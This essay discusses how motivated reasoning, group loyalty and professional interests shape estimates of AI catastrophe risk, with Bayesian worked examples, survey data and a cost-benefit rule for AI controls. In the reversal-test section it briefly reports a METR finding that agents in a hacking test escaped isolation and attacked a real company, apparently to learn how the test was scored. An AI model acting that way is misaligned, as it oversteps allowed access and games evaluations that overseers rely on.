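*The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000) examines the common finding that people who think a technology is risky also tend to think it has little benefit. In one experiment, this tendency grew stronger when people had to answer under time pressure, which left less room for analysis. In another, people received information designed to change how favourably they saw a technology. Those who learned that its benefits were high also judged its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks.

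Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment in two larger studies, reported in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, and largely confirmed its results. The exception was that telling people a technology had few benefits didn't make them think it was riskier.

The heuristic can make people's estimates of AI risk too low or too high. A person who reads that AI helped design a useful drug may lower their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and a person who is angry that AI companies used artists' work without paying them may raise theirs. Neither fact is evidence about whether people can control advanced AI.

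The two mechanisms can also work against each other. If someone likes AI but wants the government to regulate it, the first attitude gives them a reason to play down the danger and the second a reason to play it up. If someone likes AI and dislikes regulation, both attitudes give them a reason to play down the danger, and a survey of such people couldn't show which one was responsible.

### Offering a more welcome remedy

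If dislike of a remedy makes people reject evidence of a problem, a remedy they like better should make them more willing to accept that evidence. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth. All the participants judged the same study of climate change, but some first read about geoengineering as a supplement to limits on emissions. Those readers were less divided along cultural lines over whether the study was valid.

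*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, reported that people who read about geoengineering were slightly *more* concerned about climate change than a control group. The Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind the experiment, found no support for the fear that talk of geoengineering would make the public complacent.

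A smaller divide doesn't necessarily mean that people's beliefs are more accurate, because the gap can narrow when doubters accept more of the evidence or when believers accept less of it. The small rise in concern about the climate makes it less likely that only the believers changed their views, although such concern is not the same as trust in one study.

*Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (Skuce, 2015) argues that the experiment rested on a false premise, because the article it used misdescribed mainstream views of geoengineering. This is a good objection to using the result to decide how to inform the public, since an accurate article might have had no such effect. It matters less to the question of whether disliking a policy changes belief in the problem, because readers respond to what they believe about a remedy, whether or not it is true.

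### Bias or reasonable distrust

Most of these experiments compare how people with different politics respond to the same information. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath, writing about climate change, pointed out that even people who want only to be accurate will respond differently if they trust different sources. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a related criticism of experiments on political bias in general. They argued that Republicans and Democrats start with different beliefs as well as different wishes, so a difference in their responses may not come from their wishes.

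Even sound reasoning can produce the pattern Campbell and Kay found. Suppose a reader is 50% sure that temperatures will rise by 3.2°F. She thinks a careful scientist has a 90% chance of predicting this rise if it is going to happen and a 10% chance if it isn't, while a campaigner would predict it either way.

- If the prediction comes with a proposal for green technology, she thinks there is an 80% chance that a careful scientist wrote it. The likelihood ratio is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2), or 3.3, and her 50% rises to 77%.
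- If it comes with a proposal for a carbon tax, she thinks there is only a 20% chance that a careful scientist wrote it. The ratio is (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or 1.2, and her 50% rises to 54%.

Her belief in the problem depends on the remedy, yet she has followed Bayes' rule both times and needn't care what the answer is.

This explanation fits some experiments better than others. The climate prediction came from the IPCC in both versions, so for this explanation to hold, the proposal must have changed what readers thought of the IPCC or of whoever was quoting it. That could account for some of a 33-point gap, but probably not all. In the gun study, according to Sunstein, one version told people that gun control would increase break-ins. A supporter of gun control who is confident that this is false has a fair reason to doubt what the same author says about how serious break-ins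 are.

Distrust can also come from bias. If the reader's dislike of carbon taxes led her to decide years ago that climate scientists were campaigners, she can apply Bayes' rule perfectly today and still be wrong.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, separates the two explanations with an experiment. Participants answered factual questions on politically charged subjects, such as crime, immigration and climate change, by giving their median guess, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. The message came from a source that was always right or from one that was always wrong, and participants had to judge how likely it was to have come from the accurate source.

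A person who follows Bayes' rule learns nothing about the source from such a message. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer is higher than her guess, so she expects the accurate source to send "higher" half the time. She expects the same of the inaccurate source, which sends "higher" whenever the answer is lower. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, whatever her politics. Thaler's participants nevertheless trusted messages more when they supported conclusions that suited their politics, and neither their earlier beliefs nor their earlier trust can explain this.

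The method depends on people giving their true median. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is above the number she gave should raise her trust in a source from 50% to 60% when it tells her the answer is higher. The experiment measures a preference for political conclusions in general, so it doesn't show how much of the bias comes from dislike of a remedy.

### Who is most affected

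Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, ran a non-political experiment that gave people a financial reason to hope for one answer. A computer secretly chose urn X or urn Y, and participants saw the colour of one ball from it. The urn could have come from either of two carts with different mixtures of purple and orange balls, so the same colour could point to X if the urn came from one cart and to Y if it came from the other. In some rounds, the payment was the same for both urns. In others, participants earned more if the urn was X, although the higher payment was not evidence that it was.

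More than 60% of participants took both carts into account, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. About 17% chose the cart that best fitted the ball they had seen and ignored the other, and the rest hardly revised their beliefs. The extra money for X raised belief in X by 8.4 percentage points among the people who chose one cart, but by only 0.5 points among those who took both into account. The average increase across all participants was 1.7 points.

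Choosing one explanation can magnify a small bias. Suppose someone draws a purple ball without knowing whether it came from urn X or urn Y, or whether the urns were in cart A or cart B, all equally likely beforehand. Purple balls make up 60% of X and 40% of Y in cart A, but 40% of X and 70% of Y in cart B. The probability that the ball came from X is therefore 60% if the cart is A and 36% if it is B. Cart B fits the draw slightly better, so someone who relies only on the best-fitting cart should say 36%. If hoping for X makes her overrate cart A just enough to switch, she says 60%. Someone who instead averages the two probabilities, weighting each by how likely its cart is, starts at 48%. If the same hope raises the weight she gives cart A from 48% to 55%, her answer rises only to 49%.

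The size of the affected group is uncertain. When Qiao allowed some types of participant to answer more erratically than others, about a third of participants appeared to choose one cart, though the money still affected this third significantly more than the rest. A small payment in a laboratory may also be a poor guide to the effect of a political conviction held for decades.

Still, the result suggests that it is useful to weigh more than one explanation when reading news about AI. The models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range may have done so because they are dangerously capable or because a router had the wrong settings. If a reader accepts only one of these explanations, a slight preference between them can decide whether the reader is alarmed or indifferent. Miriam weighed both, so a slight preference was less likely to change her view that much.

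### The evidence on AI

In surveys, people who fear AI also tend to support regulating it. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who thought current regulation wasn't strict enough had a 59.8% chance of being strongly concerned that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% for those who thought regulation was appropriate. Worried people may want more regulation, which would be reasonable, or people who want more regulation may have talked themselves into worrying. Distrust of technology companies could also cause both.

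*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had people choose between different ways of regulating AI. Those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity more strongly preferred regulation aimed at safety to regulation aimed at innovation. Whether they were on the left or the right made little difference. This is a reason to expect less solution aversion over AI than over climate change, where Campbell and Kay found the effect among people whose ideology conflicted with the remedy. The difference between left and right may grow if political parties take firmer sides on AI.

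In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) tested whether people's views on AI regulation distort how they read evidence about AI. They asked 1,692 German adults about AI that issues parking permits, and another sample of 2,464 about self-driving cars and AI that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Each participant saw a small table of results and had to say which of two systems performed better.

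One table showed 348 satisfied and 98 dissatisfied applicants for human clerks, and 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied for AI. The clerks had more satisfied applicants, but the AI had a higher satisfaction rate, 83% against 78%. Other people saw the numbers swapped, so that the clerks had the higher rate. A comparison group saw the same numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", so their opinions of AI could not affect how they read the table.

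People's general feelings about AI affected their answers in all three cases. For parking permits, people were about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to choose the right answer when it strongly matched their feelings, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly conflicted with them.

Views on regulation had a patchier effect:

- For parking permits, they made no significant difference.
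- For self-driving cars, there was a mild effect, but Hemesath and Tepe advise caution because the comparison group showed a slight trend of its own.
- For reoffending, people were up to 15 points less likely to choose correctly when the right answer conflicted with their view of regulation, but no more likely when it matched.

Hemesath and Tepe therefore call regulatory preferences only a "selective" source of bias. Poor measurement could be part of the reason. People's answers to the regulation questions were so inconsistent with one another that the researchers used only one, which asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. They measured feelings about AI with two much more reliable scales. One rough question will usually show a weaker effect than a good scale, even if the underlying bias is equally strong.

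Some of the apparent bias may also be sensible guessing. In the parking study, people who saw the human and AI labels chose correctly only 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. Someone who can't work out the percentages might reasonably guess that the system they already thought was better had performed better.

No published study appears to have tested solution aversion on catastrophic AI risk. Hemesath and Tepe asked how well AI does particular jobs, and they didn't vary the remedy. A proper test would give everyone the same evidence from the same source. Some readers would also see a proposal for a licensing law, others a less contentious remedy such as public money for safety research, and the rest no remedy. All three groups would then estimate the danger, assuming no further controls. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show whether seeing a remedy led people to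 lower or raise their estimates.

### The reversal test

Individuals can still check their own reasoning, and the best way is to rate the evidence before learning which policy it favours. This is hard with news about AI, since it is usually obvious which side an alarming story helps, but a reader can often judge how good a test is without looking at the result. For example, a colleague could describe the Zero Energy range to Daniel, including the faulty router, and ask how informative he would find the test without mentioning its result.

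Someone who already knows the result can imagine that the same evidence favours the opposite policy and rate it again. Daniel and Ruth both estimate the risk without a licensing law at 10%, and then read METR's report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Daniel says it is unsurprising that agents hacked during a hacking test. He gives the report a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises his estimate to 14%.

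He then imagines that the attack has become the main argument *against* licensing. The law would leave advanced AI to a few large companies, and its opponents cite the attack as proof that large companies can't control their own systems. Daniel realises that he would then have stressed that the agents were supposed to be isolated and broke into a real company. Those facts matter just as much when they help the other side, so he raises his ratio to 2.5 and his estimate to 22%.

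Ruth, who supports the law, had given the report a ratio of 6 and raised her estimate to 40%. When she imagines opponents of the law using the attack in the same way, she points out that the agents were taking a hacking test, and that METR thought they had attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. She had read both facts the first time but passed over them. She lowers her ratio to 4 and her estimate to 31%.

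They still disagree, and they may have honest reasons to. Daniel can also accept the higher risk and still oppose the law. If he still thinks the law would remove a twentieth of the risk, his estimate of its effect has risen only from 0.5 percentage points to 1.1.

Daniel could also keep the evidence the same and imagine a remedy he would welcome, which is closer to what Campbell and Kay did. If he would find the report more convincing as an argument for a research prize than for licensing, his dislike of licensing is probably affecting his estimate.

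Imagining a different policy is less reliable than not knowing the policy, because people can be wrong about how they would have reacted. Campbell and Kay, Thaler and Qiao measured bias but didn't test whether this kind of exercise reduces it. Someone whose rating stays the same may be unbiased, or may not have tried hard to imagine the other policy.

The test can also help distinguish reasonable distrust from bias. Daniel may discount warnings from large AI companies because he thinks they want a licensing law that would keep out smaller competitors. He should ask whether he is equally wary when the same companies say their models are safe, since they profit from that too. Ruth may dismiss those reassurances because the companies have products to sell. She should ask whether she is equally wary of warnings from groups that raise money by campaigning for regulation.

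## How party and professional group affect revision

People can misjudge a danger because of what their friends, colleagues or political party believe about it. Identity-protective cognition is accepting or rejecting factual claims to stay in good standing with one's group. People can do this without having any opinion about the remedy. Someone who supports licensing could still play down the danger of AI because everyone he eats lunch with treats the danger as a joke.

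Kahan, Peters and colleagues argued in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017) that it can make sense for an individual to believe what her group believes. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, so she loses little by being wrong. If she disagrees with the people around her, she could lose their trust and perhaps her job. But when all voters do this, their country takes much longer to agree on facts that affect them all.

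They also thought that few factual questions become tests of loyalty. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for instance. How much identity-protective cognition distorts beliefs about AI therefore depends on whether AI risk has come to divide groups.

### Does skill with numbers help?

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers are less biased by asking 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of results. For some, the table showed whether a new skin cream made rashes better or worse. For others, the same numbers showed whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. As with the tables that Hemesath and Tepe gave to German adults, comparing the raw counts led to the wrong answer, and 59% of participants answered wrongly.

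More numerate people did better on the table about skin cream whatever their politics, but on the table about handguns they did much better only if the right answer suited their politics. On the handgun table, people whose politics suited the right answer were more likely to find it than people whose politics it contradicted. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who got three out of nine questions right on a numeracy test, and 45 points among those who got seven right.

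Kahan and colleagues propose that people check a result more carefully when they dislike it. A quick look at the table suggests an answer, and people who like that answer stop there. People who dislike it look for a mistake, but only the numerate ones find it. If this is right, teaching people to reason better could make political disagreements about facts worse.

Most later studies have not found that numerate people are more biased. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people's politics biased their answers, but did not find that numeracy made the bias worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) got a similar result from 746 Western Europeans who read about immigration. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables about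 subjects such as masks and vaccines and found no sign of political bias.

Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication in 2021, and reviewers describe its results differently. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the studies in which people did worse on the political version of the problem than on the neutral one. Other reviewers call it a failure to replicate the numeracy effect, or a mixed result.

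Gelman (2018), in *Dan Kahan tells this story*, published an email in which Kahan told Ballarini and Sloman that it was misleading to say they had failed to replicate his finding. Their sample differed from his in size and in how much its members varied in numeracy and ideology. The objection is reasonable, because a study with few highly numerate people could easily miss an effect that appears only among them.

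*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports a study designed to meet the objection. The researchers recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics, and this gap was about the same at every level of numeracy.

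On gun control, the original topic, the pattern even leaned in the opposite direction, with a political gap of 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half. But this difference could be due to chance, since only about 470 people saw the gun table if the five topics had equal shares of the sample.

Part of the 9.3-point gap could come from people guessing based on what they already believed, as in Hemesath and Tepe's parking study, but the gap fell only to 8.1 points when Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's earlier beliefs about the topic. This is better evidence for a political bias than for Kahan's claim that the bias is stronger in people who are good with numbers. An AI researcher's skill at statistics isn't a reason to assume she is unbiased or to suspect her of extra bias.

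Presenting data more simply may reduce political bias more than improving people's numerical skill. Gustafsson and colleagues gave people a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for Islamic extremism. Instructions for doing the calculation reduced political bias in how people read the table only slightly, but adding percentages reduced it substantially. Someone reading about an AI test can likewise work out the success rates before considering which side the results support.

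### Does one side respond worse to evidence?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, whether the two are equally rigid, or whether people at both extremes are the most rigid. Researchers from all three camps designed a study together, which Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity and could agree on only one, how much people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

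In one study, 6,181 American participants rated the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100, read about research supporting each claim, and rated it again. The claims came in pairs, and each participant saw one claim from each pair. For example, one claim was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its partner was that state economies do better under Republican governors.

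Depending on the claim, 54% to 68% of participants moved towards the evidence, while 11% to 25% moved away from it. In the first of two studies, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less. The researchers agreed that these differences were very small but disagreed about which theory the differences supported. Some saw a small, consistent tendency for conservatives to be more rigid, and others saw a difference close to zero.

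The study can't show whether both sides resist *unwelcome* evidence. A liberal who moves 25 points on evidence that favours Democrats and 5 points on evidence that favours Republicans has the same average as someone who moves 15 points each time. Comparing the averages of liberals and conservatives would reveal a bias that is stronger on one side, but two equal biases would cancel out.

The researchers also chose sources that both sides trusted about equally. People usually hear about AI from politicians, companies and journalists whom they trust to very different degrees, so party could matter more outside the study. Still, the results give Ruth no good reason to assume that Daniel will respond badly to evidence just because he votes for the other party.

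### What the polls show about AI

The difference between Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI has changed a good deal since 2023, according to Pew Research Center surveys. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives the figures on concern, and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center) gives those on confidence. Both count independents with the party they lean towards.

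| View | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| | 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned in June 2025, after concern had risen among Democrats from 31% in 2021 and fallen among Republicans by 9 points since 2023. If both trends continued, Democrats would soon be the more worried party. The question was also about daily life, which covers jobs, privacy and much else, so the answers are weak evidence of how likely people think a catastrophe is.

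Overall percentages can hide changes like these. The share of all adults with little or no confidence in AI companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, even though Republicans had become more confident and Democrats less.

Other surveys show similar divisions. In the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Anthropic, first included in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada, in which respondents' beliefs about AI's effects on jobs and prices tended to follow their existing political preferences.

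Democrats and Republicans agree more about protecting the public from AI than about working with other countries on it. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said regulation should prioritize protecting the public over promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) also reports that about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. That split matters for controls like the ones Miriam is considering, which require international coordination as well as a law.

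### A change of president

Confidence in the government changed the most in the Pew figures. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term, they were 13 points less likely.

This reversal looks like an effect of party cues, which are signals about what a party or its leaders think that people use to form their own opinions. Few voters follow AI policy closely, but most know which party holds the presidency. The reversal also appeared early, before the government had had much time to show how well it would do. In late March 2025, nine weeks after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats already trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop.

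But the Pew question was about the government, and a new administration had reversed earlier federal oversight of AI. Someone who thinks effective regulation means strict rules would have good reason to lose confidence in the government, while someone who thinks it means leaving companies free to compete would have good reason to gain it. Both could reason well from the same facts and still change their views in opposite directions. They could also do so before seeing any results, because Trump had said during the campaign what he planned to do.

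A change of president is a much weaker reason to revise beliefs about the technology. Miriam might lower her 80% chance that a law passes. She might also raise her 5% chance of catastrophe under controls if she thought the new officials would enforce them badly. But she would have little reason to change her 60% chance that dangerous AI arrives by 2100. If a poll asked how dangerous AI would be without further controls, and the parties' answers swapped after an election, party cues would be a far more likely explanation than they are for the Pew result.

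Confidence in companies falls in between. The companies are mostly the same ones as in 2024, but they now face less federal oversight, which might change how they behave. In early 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. This could explain why confidence in Anthropic doesn't lean Republican, as confidence in OpenAI does. Republicans may have followed their president's lead, or they may have disapproved of the refusal itself.

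An experiment could separate party cues from these other reasons by describing the same policy to everyone and varying only who supports it. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen did this with welfare policy in 2003. Students' opinions of a proposal depended much more on which party they thought had endorsed it than on how generous it was.

Researchers could describe an AI licensing law and tell a random third of participants that Republican leaders support it, a third that Democratic leaders do, and the rest nothing about its supporters. They should ask separately how dangerous AI would be without the law, how much the law would help, and whether participants support it. If the endorsement changed only the last two answers, participants might be trusting their party's judgement of a complicated bill. If it also changed the first answer, party loyalty would be affecting their beliefs about the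 danger. The survey Dolan described can't show whether this happens, because it didn't vary what people heard from their leaders.

Events may provide a rougher test. The Fox News poll took place four months before Trump and Xi Jinping set up their dialogue on AI. If later polls show that support for international coordination has risen among Republicans but not among Democrats, party cues would be one likely cause. Another would be that Republicans expect a president they trust to negotiate a better agreement.

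### Professions and what they have at stake

People who work on AI may care more about their colleagues' opinions than their party's. They also have more to lose than most voters, because they could lose their income as well as their friends if they change their minds.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's AI, has said he resisted the argument that AI could be catastrophic. He had known about the argument for years and had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the subject, *Human Compatible*, but by his own account he didn't take it seriously enough until after ChatGPT was released. In an August 2023 blog post and later interviews, he explained that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work could do great harm, and that he too had wanted to feel good about his work.

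Bengio's testimony is useful because few scientists admit to such a bias. But it relies on his memory of why he held a view he now rejects, and people who change their minds often judge their old reasons harshly. ChatGPT was also new evidence about what AI could do, so part of his revision may have been an ordinary response to that evidence. Researchers with similar histories don't all respond in the same way. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, still rejects the argument that the other two came to accept.

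Bengio now leads a non-profit that works on AI safety, so he might now have something to lose by concluding that the danger is small. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen argued more generally that many experts on AI risk make their living from pessimism and that readers should discount their warnings. His firm invests in AI companies, so readers could discount his optimism for the same reason.

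Most groups in the debate have something to lose by revising in either direction.

| Group | Possible cost of deciding the risk is higher | Possible cost of deciding the risk is lower |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Their work may be harmful, and leaving it would cost them pay and shares | A company known for caution loses a selling point |
| Safety researchers | Their work so far may have been inadequate | They may lose grants, jobs and a sense of purpose |
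| Critics of present harms, such as biased algorithms | Money and attention may move to other problems | They lose one argument for regulating the companies |
| Advocates of faster development | Their investments may suffer, and their allies may turn on them | If AI is safer because it is less capable, their investments may be worth less |

A developer with valuable shares probably has more money to lose by changing their mind about AI risk than a safety researcher on a grant, though the researcher may find it harder to get another job. We can't infer from a difference between two groups that membership caused it, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become safety researchers, and people who think it is safe are more likely to join a company that builds it. Comparing the same people's estimates before and after they changed jobs would be more informative.

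When people have an interest in a conclusion, their testimony is weaker evidence for it and stronger evidence against it. Suppose a company's chief scientist would call its new model safe 95% of the time if it is safe and 80% of the time if it is dangerous. If she calls it safe, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is only about 1.2. She would call it dangerous 20% of the time if it is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe, so if she does, the ratio in favour of danger is 4. For a campaigner whose funding depends on the danger, the same numbers apply in reverse, so her warning has a ratio of about 1.2 in favour of danger and her admission that a model is safe has a ratio of 4 in favour of safety.

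It is harder to judge how much to discount claims from people with mixed interests. An AI company's warning may go against its interest in selling the product, but it may also advertise how powerful the product is. A critic who focuses on AI's present harms has an interest in saying that talk of extinction distracts from them, and she may be right. If she is, extinction gets too much attention, but that is not evidence about how probable it is.

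Interests matter less when people publish evidence that others can check. If the chief scientist releases her test results and an independent group reproduces them, her shares are no longer much evidence about whether the results are correct.

### Trusting colleagues for good reasons

Forecasters can reasonably treat their peers' revisions as evidence, since those peers may know more than they do. Changing your mind because your colleagues have changed theirs is therefore not necessarily a sign of loyalty. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely the colleagues would be to hold their view if it were true than if it were false.

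Suppose Miriam thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. A colleague who has spent months testing models tells her that it is. She thinks he would say this 70% of the time if it were true and 30% if it weren't, a ratio of about 2.3, so she moves to 70%. If three equally reliable colleagues had each reached that conclusion from separate work, the combined ratio would be about 12.7 and she would move to 93%. But if two of them were only repeating what the first had told them, she should stay at 70%.

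Now suppose that people who doubt the danger don't get promoted in Miriam's office. A colleague there has a 90% chance of saying that AI is hard to control if it is, and an 80% chance of saying so if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.1, so a colleague's opinion should move her only from 50% to 53%. If she moves to 70% anyway, she is either overestimating how independent her colleagues are or trying to fit in.

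A voter with no time to study an AI bill may do well to take the position of a party that shares her values. The party's values are a much poorer guide to whether AI is hard to control, so she should follow it on that question only if it gets its facts from people who know the subject.

### Three checks

The simplest check is to hide the source. Miriam can ask someone to remove the names from a report before she reads it, and then write down the likelihood ratio she would give its evidence. She can revise that ratio when she learns who wrote the report, because a careful laboratory's results deserve more weight than a careless one's. If she doubles it on learning that the report came from her own side, she should be able to name something in the authors' record that justifies the change. The check works badly for a report whose methods she can't judge, since the authors' reputation may be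 the best evidence she has.

She should also form an estimate before she hears her group's. Once she knows that everyone in her office says 20%, she can't easily tell whether she would have reached that number alone. A team can have its members privately write down their estimates and reasons before a meeting. If their estimates converge after they hear one another's reasons, they may have learned something, though they may be copying if the estimates converge just as much after they see only the numbers.

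The last check is whether group membership predicts people's revisions better than the evidence does. Suppose a group of safety researchers and a group of developers both read an alarming report and a reassuring one, and everyone records a likelihood ratio for danger after each report. Here are two invented sets of averages they might produce.

| | Safety researchers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence matters more** | | |
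| Alarming report | 3 | 2.5 |
| Reassuring report | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Membership matters more** | | |
| Alarming report | 4 | 0.8 |
| Reassuring report | 1.5 | 0.3 |

In the upper half of the table, both groups become more worried after the alarming report and less worried after the reassuring one. In the lower half, the safety researchers become more worried after both reports and the developers become less worried after both, so knowing someone's group would be enough to predict the direction of their change.

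The comparison should use likelihood ratios instead of changes in percentage points, because the two groups probably start from different estimates, as Helen and Owen did.

Even the lower half of the table wouldn't prove that anyone had disregarded the facts, because members of a group sometimes share information that outsiders lack. The developers might know that their company had already fixed the fault described in the alarming report. They could tell the safety researchers or show them the test results, and everyone could then record a new ratio. If the groups remained as far apart as before, private information would no longer be a good explanation for the difference.

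## Judging a policy once the risk has been estimated

A policy is worth adopting for its effect on a risk if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss from the catastrophe, exceeds the loss from the policy. Both losses have to be in the same units, which can be money, years of medical progress or anything else the decision-maker cares about. Miriam thinks binding controls on AI would cut the risk of catastrophe from 12% to 3%. That reduction of 9 percentage points would make the controls worth adopting if the loss from them is less than 9% of the loss from the catastrophe.

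Miriam can use the rule without putting an exact price on human extinction. She only needs to judge whether the controls would cost more or less than 9% of that price. Some people think extinction would be so bad that no ordinary cost could come close. They would support the controls on any of her figures, unless the controls made extinction more likely in some other way.

Suppose Miriam puts the cost of the controls at 6% of the loss, so she supports them. If she learned of the safety technique that halves the harm, the policy effect would fall to 4.5 points and she should oppose the controls. She should also oppose them if she learned instead that inspectors are poor at spotting dangerous models, because the effect would then fall to 4.8 points.

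These are very different reasons to withdraw support. The safety technique makes AI less dangerous. The poor inspectors raise her overall estimate to 10.1%, so she would oppose the controls even though she thinks a catastrophe is more likely than before. She should then look for a better policy, because there is still a 12% risk to reduce. Neither change of mind would show that she had invented the danger to get a law passed.

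Bad news about AI doesn't always strengthen the case for a policy either. When Miriam learned that AI was becoming harder to monitor, her overall risk estimate rose to 11.4%, but the policy effect stayed at 9 points. Someone who became keener on the controls after that news would be responding to the size of the danger rather than to what the controls would do about it.

The 9-point effect depends on the controls being in force, which takes coordination as well as a law. Miriam thinks coordination has an even chance of holding if a law passes, so the expected effect of passing the law is only 4.5 points. The expected cost may also be lower. If the law costs 6% of the loss when coordination holds and 2% when it fails, the expected cost is 4%, and the law is just worth passing. It would not be worth passing if the cost stayed at 6% after every other country had dropped out.

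### Side effects and the value of waiting

Controls on AI could make other disasters more or less likely. If they slowed vaccine research and raised the risk of an equally terrible pandemic by 1 point, they would reduce the overall risk by 8 points instead of 9. Controls might also leave the most powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or governments. On the other hand, inspectors looking for catastrophic dangers might catch models that help people commit fraud. Miriam should add these effects to her calculation only if her figures don't already include them. Her 5% chance of catastrophe with controls, for example, should already account for developers moving to countries with laxer rules.

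She could also wait. Suppose she is unsure how good the inspectors are and thinks the policy's effect is equally likely to be 9 points or 4.8 points. She would learn which is right from a two-year trial of inspections.

Adopting the controls now would have an average effect of 6.9 points at a cost of 6, for a net gain of 0.9. If she waits for the trial, she will adopt them only if the inspectors prove good. That gives a net gain of 3 points half the time, or 1.5 on average, as long as the delay does no harm.

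But dangerous AI might arrive during the trial. If the delay cut the effect of good inspections from 9 points to 8.1, waiting would gain 1.05 points on average, still slightly better than acting now. If the delay cut the effect to 7.2 points, waiting would gain only 0.6 points, and she should adopt the controls at once.

Waiting has no advantage if nobody runs the trial. Waiting is also less useful if a government can easily repeal the controls, because it can adopt them now and drop them if the inspectors prove poor. A law that expires after two years unless Congress renews it would make them easier to drop.

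### Asking experts what a policy would do

Miriam's figures are invented. Real estimates of policy effects mostly come from experts. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and threats to public safety such as biological weapons. Depending on the kind of risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would help. Between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before a model's release would help, and 51% to 78% agreed about danger thresholds, set by an outside body, that would force a company to halt development or deployment.

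These percentages measure how many experts expect a benefit, not how large they expect it to be. If 90% of experts thought incident reporting would cut a risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, and 60% thought a forced halt would cut it by five points, reporting would still rank higher.

Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Their survey therefore doesn't account for poor inspectors, who can halve Miriam's policy effect. The researchers acknowledged that the assumption may have made the measures look too effective. They left out costs and warned that experts who agreed a measure would work did not necessarily want governments to adopt it. Only a quarter of the people invited completed the survey, and people from industry were 17% of those invited but 8% of those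 who answered. The survey can help identify which measures deserve a closer look, but it doesn't provide a policy effect to put into the rule.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that the AI risks they knew about would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and organisations took no further measures specific to AI, and again if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

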